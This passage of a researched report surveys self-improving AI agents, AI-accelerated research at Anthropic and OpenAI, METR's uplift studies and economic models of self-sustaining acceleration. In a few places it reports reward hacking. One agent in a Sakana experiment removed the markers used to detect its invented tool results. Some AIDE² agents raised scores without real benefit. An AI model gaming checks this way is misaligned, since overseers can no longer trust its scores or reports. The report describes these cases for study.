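3. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks, and up to 200 if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of its children (agents made directly from it) that can still edit code. The weight is

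1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its working children. An agent that scores 40 per cent and has no children is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 50 per cent and has four. This keeps the search from concentrating on one early success. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

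After 80 rounds, the score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view a file by line number, to replace a piece of text without rewriting the file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Human engineers had already built these features into their own agents. The system started from a deliberately crude agent and came close to the best open-source agent at the time, which scored 51 per cent on the same SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

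Only part of that gain came from self-improvement in the strict sense. When the original agent made every edit, the best score was 39 per cent, so letting improved agents do the editing added 11 of the 30 points. Full runs are expensive and scores are noisy, so chance may explain some of the difference. The archive mattered more, as the score reached only 23 per cent when each agent replaced the last.

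The system also couldn't change how it chose parents or scored agents. Even when a system can't change its scoring method, the scores can be misleading. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, reported a separate experiment that aimed to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

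The system tested in August in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores among the original loop's successors. In the original loop, each edit responds to a single failure, which might be a quirk of that task. The new system also compares one agent's behaviour on two tasks, or two agents' behaviour on the same task. If one agent fixed a bug and another didn't, the difference between their logs is a good clue to what the second agent lacks.

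With a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to about 93 per cent in 40 hours on eight chips. An earlier successor, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do, reached 77.9 per cent with the same number of edits and tests. On a subset of only 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, or six more bugs fixed.

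*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent that does machine-learning research. The system, AIDE², gives every version the same dollar budget, so a version can't win by spending more. It also uses data withheld from the agents to decide which versions to keep. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

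Srikanth and colleagues then put an improved version in charge of making the edits, to see whether a better researcher would also be better at making improvements. After 50 rounds it reached 0.780, while the human-built agent reached 0.782 in the same role. Each score is an average of only three runs, too few to tell the two apart.

### Programs that find better algorithms

An agent can also improve the methods and infrastructure used to build the next model, without changing itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. A person supplies a description of the problem, a working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt, has Gemini models suggest changes, and uses the evaluator to run and score the results. It stores the good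 ones in a database and uses them in later prompts. A fast model generates many of the suggestions, while a stronger model contributes fewer but better ones.

AlphaEvolve produced a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. It also made an important matrix calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that calculation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. This is a modest form of self-improvement, because a Gemini model helped to speed up Gemini's training.

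Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is a far bigger gain than Gemini's 1 per cent, perhaps because Google's code was already more efficient.

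Znews' *Google gây sốc* reports that AlphaEvolve has also improved five records for Ramsey numbers, some of them 20 years old. For example, AlphaEvolve raised the proven minimum for R(3,13) from 60 to 61. R(3,13) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees a group of either three who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers.

The evaluator is the hard part for people to supply. A loose one can give high scores to useless solutions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

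A proof can sometimes check a model's work better than a score can. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) used teams of Gemini 4 agents to write programs for future quantum computers. The agents also had to prove in Lean that each program was correct and stayed within its stated resources. Estimated resource requirements fell by factors of 2.49 to 290, according to Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026), though today's quantum computers are too small to run many of these programs.

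### Notes, and learning on the job

AlphaEvolve works on problems that someone has defined in advance, whereas an employee improves mostly by picking up things that nobody wrote down. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models can't learn this way, and that AI companies' own behaviour shows it.

Companies were spending heavily on training environments that teach models skills such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't, because people don't need a special course for every program they might one day use.

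Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small judgements, which change from day to day. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each judgement.

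He also answered the objection that companies only need to train an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn like people. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had struggled with for most of a century.

The dilemma leaves out an intermediate case. An Excel training environment might pay for itself within months, so a company could sensibly build one even if it expected models to learn on the job two years later. The spending shows at most that companies don't expect this ability very soon. Mathematical results from 2026 also weaken his answer about the automated researcher, since models that can't learn on the job have now settled the Navier–Stokes problem and, with a mathematician's help, the Riemann hypothesis. Still, a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing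 a new way of learning requires slow and expensive training runs.

People who disagree with Patel usually point to three substitutes for on-the-job learning. One is a long context, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for in an interview with Patel in February 2026. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read, so a model can take in a new employee's first week of documents at once. But storing the internal states for that much text would take 147 gigabytes even for the small Qwen3-8B, and more text doesn't always help. The first version of AIDE² put its whole history into every prompt. The final version did better with short summaries, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter, though other parts of its code had changed too.

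A second substitute is a memory file, in which the agent saves lessons for later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, studied agents that could rewrite their own method of improvement, and some built a memory. One tried to predict which papers a conference would accept. It recorded that version 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step was to combine them. When version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers, the agent noted that it had over-corrected and set a target for the next attempt.

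This is fairly close to how a careful person learns from mistakes, but it works best for lessons that can be put into words. The biologist probably couldn't write down how she recognises a macrophage. An agent could save labelled pictures instead, but it would have to find the pattern in them again each time.

The third substitute is frequent retraining. It can store skills that can't be put into words, but new training tends to damage old skills. SEAL's model, for example, got worse at earlier passages as it learned new ones. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a way to reduce the damage. They use the same model as a teacher, with a worked example in its prompt, and as a student, without the example. Training then moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. Because the model learns from answers in its own style, its weights change less. It learned several skills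 in sequence while losing much less of what it already knew.

These are useful advances, but the experiments involve narrow tasks and mostly small models, whereas Patel was writing about someone who gets better at a whole job over months. He still expects significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and human-level AI within a decade or two.

### Does the gain carry over?

A system can get better at the tasks used to score it without getting better at anything else. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is an extreme case, since it is useful only for scheduling. A cheaper way to train, by contrast, can help with everything the next model learns, provided that it still works at full size, which isn't guaranteed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance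 and the strong model's potential, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers in a week. But the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models.

Notes about a particular job carry over least to other jobs. For example, a record of how one laboratory stains its slides may mislead an agent working in another.

Changes to the weights can improve performance on more kinds of task. Absolute Zero trained models only on programming puzzles, yet one of them gained 15 points on average in mathematics and 5 in coding. That model had started as a coding specialist, so it had more room to improve in mathematics. Both subjects also have answers that a computer can check, so the result provides little evidence about whether such training helps with work that is harder to check, a question on which Ruthenis and *AI 2027* disagree.

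Researchers have tested scaffolds most thoroughly, because they can freeze the improved code and run it on something new:

| System | Improved on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 per cent | 28.9 per cent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 per cent | 24.5 per cent |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 per cent | 26.7 per cent |
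| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 per cent | 55.0 per cent |

Practice on real bugs helped with short exercises almost as much as practice on the exercises themselves. Practice on the exercises helped much less with real bugs. The Mendel system gained 42 points on the Polyglot exercises but only 10 and 13 on the two sets of real bugs.

An improved scaffold can also work with a different model, though not always. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, while the original agent scored 19. Its best Polyglot agent outscored the original by only about one point with a different model, so much of that agent's improvement must have been specific to the model used to develop it.

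The improvements in AIDE² extended beyond coding benchmarks. Its improved agents made a physics-based weather model's forecasts more accurate by changing its numerical methods, although the tasks used to select the agents included nothing similar. The agents also cheated less. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which an agent improved its score without a matching real benefit fell from 55 to 32 per cent. The agents had not been selected for honesty, but the hidden data had made some kinds of cheating useless.

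The hyperagents faced the hardest test, which was to show that skill at improving would itself carry over to a new task. After practising on conference papers and robot training, they had to build a grader for olympiad mathematics. In 50 rounds their graders' accuracy rose from 0 to 63 per cent, while agents without that practice typically stayed at 0. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first graders failed partly by giving answers in the wrong format. The head start also faded in a longer experiment where agents could keep rewriting their method of improvement. After 200 rounds, those with earlier practice reached 64 per cent and those without it reached 61, a difference small enough to be chance.

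## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, and AIDE² beat an agent that engineers had spent two years building. Results like these aren't enough to estimate how much sooner a company will finish its next model, because much of the help that AI researchers get from AI is ordinary programming, spread over thousands of small jobs.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour project writing code and the other 20 reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. If an agent lets her write the code eight times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the whole project takes 22.5, so she finishes it only 1.8 times as fast. Her output over a year might rise by more than that if faster coding lets her run useful analyses she used to skip, or by less if she spends the saved time on things that don't matter. The pace at which the company's models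 improve will probably rise by less than her output, because her extra experiments have to wait for the same chips. People call all of these multipliers "uplift", and many disagreements about AI research come from comparing one with another.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

In the first half of 2025, METR (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks in projects they had typically worked on for years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19 per cent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

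These developers knew their code so well that an assistant had little to offer them, and their projects had high standards. When METR gave an agent some of the same tasks to do on its own, the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The 19 per cent figure describes the tools of early 2025 in one demanding setting, and is now out of date. The gap between the developers' impressions of their speed and their measured speed is still relevant, because so much of the later evidence consists of people's impressions.

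METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from late 2025. Returning developers finished about 18 per cent sooner with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent sooner, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gain was probably larger. As the tools became more useful, it got harder to find developers willing to work without them, and some who did take part held back the tasks on which they most wanted AI's help. METR (2026) therefore set out to change its methods.

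One substitute is to read the records of what agents did. METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from the organisation's technical staff, according to METR. This method can give only an upper limit on the gain in productivity. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a chart that would have taken a person a day, the estimated speed-up is nearly 50 times, even if nobody would have spent a day on that chart.

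METR (2026) asked people separately about speed (how long their tasks take) and value (what they, their team or their managers would find worthwhile). Speed overstates the gain in value when people take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, and can understate it when AI makes possible a valuable task that nobody could have done before. Self-reported uplift among the engineers and researchers in the survey averaged around 2.

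### Eight times the code

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures about its own work in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

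Anthropic wrote that the factor of 8 "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. It also expected that the real uplift in March was somewhat below 4, and noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases in their answers. One of its examples shows why productivity gains are hard to measure. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes made the service more reliable, but they didn't save the company four years of salary, because nobody would have given an engineer that long to make them.

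METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its models were not yet close to automating research, relying heavily on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and framed unhelpfully, and earlier research had shown that people judge their own uplift badly. METR also thought the argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it automated all of it.

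Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a different objection to the 4-fold figure from March, arguing that an uplift of that size is very unlikely. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its staff did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares the figure with an estimate of 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who raised the alarm about Astra.

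### How much research is that?

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest standard model from economics, a researcher's output is

output = (code)^½ × (everything else)^½

so 8 times as much code gives √8, or 2.83 times as much research.

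The project at the start of this section went only 1.8 times as fast because it needed a fixed amount of code. If every project were like that, the researcher could produce at most twice as much code, even if coding took no time, because the other half of her work would take as long as before. Anthropic's engineers produce 8 times as much, so they must be using far more code for each unit of other work. The question is how much the extra code is worth.

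Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, and at higher values more of one can make up for less of the other. Kwa worked out what each value would imply, given 8 times the code:

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time still spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
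| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

The estimated uplift is about the same whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work (a high or low σ). If it is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could produce 8 times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding. The similar results are partly luck, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), the growth factor in code output at which the estimate is least sensitive to σ.

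The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. In the subset of METR's 2025 trial where Kwa could make the comparison, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task with AI as without it, so some of the growth may be longer code for the same work. Dividing the eightfold growth by 1.8 leaves 4.4, which implies an uplift of roughly 2. Researchers may also be writing programs that hardly matter, or writing code because it has become fun. But Anthropic's code output more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it, so a switch from people to models that write longer code can't explain much of that rise. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagree.

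An uplift of 2.5 for researchers does not make progress 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs chips. Kwa used a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which the speed of research and development is

(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This reconciles Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress with the 4-fold gain in output that its staff had reported a month earlier.

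### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR investigated the pace of progress directly from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

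thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of what it could see. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) The material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, the computing power used for training, the amount spent on running agents, and records of which staff had contributed what. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few things that it considered too sensitive.

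METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam used for his projections. It works roughly like an exam board's method for comparing pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, so a model doesn't have to take every test, and the index can keep rising after the older benchmarks have filled up. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the public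 index.

An analyst can detect an acceleration by fitting one straight line to benchmark scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. For example, if an index rose by 15 points a year and then by 28.5, the ratio would be 1.9. METR found this ratio for Anthropic's models since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's benchmark progress would have taken about two years.

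The date chosen for the bend can change the estimated ratio a lot when few data points follow it. In April, Anthropic's estimate was 1.86 if the bend came with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 if it came with the next model, Opus 4.6. The November figure is based on more data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October. By thezvi's account, including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

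Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed among themselves, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports. They had not expected a large acceleration. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and it depends on chips, so doubling the pace would normally require a remarkable increase in something else.

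According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80 per cent. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), rather than twice as fast. METR's 1.9 also measures something different from the 1.9 that *AI 2027* predicted for the end of 2026, which covers only the speed-up in finding better methods and excludes growth in computing power.

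Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, people with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If everyone really were 12 times as productive, research would go 3.9 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. For research to go 1.7 to 2 times as fast, they would need to be only about 2.6 to 3.5 times as productive. Not everyone uses the best model, and the formula is rough, but the simplest explanation for the gap is that people still overestimate how much AI helps them, as they did in METR's trial.

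AI mostly assisted people, who chose the direction and remained in charge. METR saw only early signs that agents working entirely alone would soon contribute more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the finding by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

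Outsiders can't check much of the argument. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and that its conclusions depended on that evidence. It conceded that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

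Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and found that the public one understated the acceleration. A few days before METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

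### What else could bend the curve

Critics of the assessment mostly pointed to Anthropic's spending on computing power, which they said seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. They also complained that the public evidence lacked rigour. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics.

Rising spending alone wouldn't make the trend steeper, because Anthropic's computing power was already growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the old trend. Compute would have to grow faster than before, and METR is confident that training compute did not. But METR's statement doesn't cover the chips that companies use to run experiments and agents. Spending on agents is hard to classify because it is both an increase in spending and the means by which AI does the research. Anthropic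 could settle part of the argument by publishing, for each quarter, how many chips its experiments used and how much training efficiency improved. If efficiency rose faster while experiments used about the same number of chips, the critics' explanation would look weak.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. It used to trail its main competitors on indexes of this kind, and METR notes that its estimate might be too high if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the rest of the industry had been improving 1.3 times as fast as Anthropic in those years, a ratio of 1.9 against Anthropic's own past would be only about 1.5 against the industry's. A company that is catching up can copy published ideas and hire people who know what worked elsewhere, so its growth should slow once it reaches the front. The three unreleased models count against this explanation, because they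 are better than anything the public has seen and the index was still climbing steeply with them. METR assessed only Anthropic, and a similar assessment of a company that was already ahead in 2025 would be a better test.

A one-off increase in the size of the training run is also a much weaker explanation now than it was in the spring, when Todd raised it after Mythos Preview jumped above the trend. A company that trains an unusually large model gets some of its future progress early and can't do the same every few months, so progress should jump once and then return to the old slope. Instead, three more models have since stayed on the steeper line.

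Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out. Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration across the industry to reasoning models, which depend on it. METR agrees that causes other than AI's help probably played a large role in late 2025. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can check, and Anthropic's index consists largely of such tasks. Part of the bend in the index could therefore reflect better training for the kinds of test it contains, with less improvement in other work. In OpenAI's records of its researchers' real tasks, the length of task that agents finish 80 per cent of the time grew by only about a quarter in seven months, which is consistent with this explanation. However, METR saw some evidence that the index had understated the growth in real-world impact.

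Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. This is fair for a single breakthrough, but the effect of several good ideas in one year would be harder to distinguish from the effect of AI's help, especially if AI contributed to some of them.

A company could get much stronger evidence by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen research teams six weeks before the others, then comparing how much each group had improved training efficiency with the same number of chips. Unlike METR's volunteers, employees couldn't simply refuse to take part. The drawback is that half the company would work more slowly for six weeks. A company in a race won't like that, though one that says it wants to slow down might accept it.

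METR's team seems right that the change is real. AI's help is the most natural explanation for a bend in the trend that has lasted across several models while training compute has grown no faster than before. The 80 per cent figure is much less certain, because it depends on redacted evidence that METR's own staff interpreted differently.

### Research that agents do alone

All of this concerns people working with AI. Whether agents can do research on their own depends heavily on how well someone has defined the problem.

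Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

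The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes a year later, and there is little waste left to remove. In April 2026 METR published an analysis of which contributions came from people and which from agents, and in July it used the contest to estimate what it calls an expenditure horizon.

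The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human engineer make equal progress. The agent's budget covers tokens and chips, and the engineer's covers wages and chips. Agents tend to make the easy gains quickly and then run out of ideas, whereas people start slowly and keep improving. In RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR published in 2024, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32. If progress is measured against spending instead of time, an agent is the better buy below the expenditure horizon and a person is the better buy above it.

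On the speedrun, METR's estimates of the agents' horizon ranged from $0, which means that people are better value at any budget, to $3,300. At $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of an engineer's time, not counting the cost of chips. So in a contest where many clever people have already found the easy improvements, the agents of mid-2026 could replace at most a few days of an expert's work. This is a reason to be cautious about the 52-fold figure, though it comes from one contest and from models that are several months old.

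Agents did better on a fresh problem. In Anthropic's experiment on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, they closed 97 per cent of the gap. They designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings with each other, working for 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and those tasks are a large part of research.

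To test judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestions better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

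Those moments favoured the models, because the researcher was wrong in all of them. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. At these rates, a model would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if researchers were wrong in at least 68 per cent of their decisions. Presumably Anthropic's researchers do better than that. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent still matters, because the test stayed the same while the models changed. A model that catches a good share of its user's mistakes is also useful even if it shouldn't make the decisions.

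### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the first stage as hundreds of thousands of interns, followed by a fully automated workforce.

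Whether OpenAI met the first goal depends on what one expects of an intern, which Altman's announcement didn't define. The goal looks roughly met for short, well-defined jobs but not yet for a whole project. According to the company's accounts of its research acceleration, published in September and November, agents working without any help by October finished nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. A summer intern who managed that in an unfamiliar company would be doing well. But interns usually also get a project of their own and have to work out over several weeks what the question is. The evidence that agents can do this is weaker, since people often stepped in on the longer tasks and agents were still much better at watching a training run than at launching one.

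OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards the automated researcher of 2028, The Indian Express reports. But its success rates can't be converted into a figure like METR's 1.9. If the slowest part of the work is a training run that occupies all the chips for two months, agents could do half of a laboratory's short tasks and the next model might still arrive only slightly sooner.

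## Could the acceleration sustain itself, and when?

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace might now stay at that level, or it might keep rising because each better model speeds up work on the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if the pace would keep rising even without more staff or chips. The paper avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others use it only for research that AI does entirely by itself.

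### Better researchers, harder problems

Better AI can do more research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The simplest model of these two effects assumes that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work a company gets from each chip. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.

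Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The time for each doubling follows in three steps:

1. One doubling of efficiency needs 1/r doublings of total research, so the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The total grows by that factor every time, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Research now goes twice as fast, so the time needed is 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as before.

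Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16.2, 21.7 | 53 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but only slightly when r is close to 1. At r = 1.2, the third doubling is only about ten weeks shorter than the first. At r = 2, ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take 3.3 years.

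Taken literally, the model makes efficiency infinite after about 110 months when r is 1.2, because the ever shorter doubling times add up to a finite total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains why this wouldn't happen. An improvement has to go into a new model before that model can help find the next improvement, and growth can run to infinity only if the time this takes shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least three months to develop. With r = 1.2, the doubling time would fall to three months after about seven years and then stop shrinking. After that, progress could speed up only if each generation brought a bigger gain than the last.

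The length of a generation also limits how much a bigger budget can speed up self-improvement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it for the number of improvements that one improvement of the same size leads to in the next generation. If that number is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the effect can grow by at most half every six months, however fast the research goes. In his model, a bigger budget makes progress faster but doesn't change whether the number is above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A rich company can therefore move quickly without reaching the threshold, and a company can also pass it some time before anyone notices. So METR's doubling doesn't by itself show whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

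Companies also learn from each other. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 improvements at that company in the next generation and 0.4 at its competitor. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### What the simple model leaves out

The simple model's most important omission is probably the computing power needed for experiments. Greenblatt's formula raises labour to the power 0.55, so a thousand times as much labour makes research only about 45 times as fast. The acceleration would then sustain itself only if r were above 1.8, instead of above 1.

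Even that formula might be too optimistic, because it lets labour make up for missing chips without limit. If labour and chips are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour would only double the speed of research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham's team, which includes both of them, describes the findings as inconclusive.

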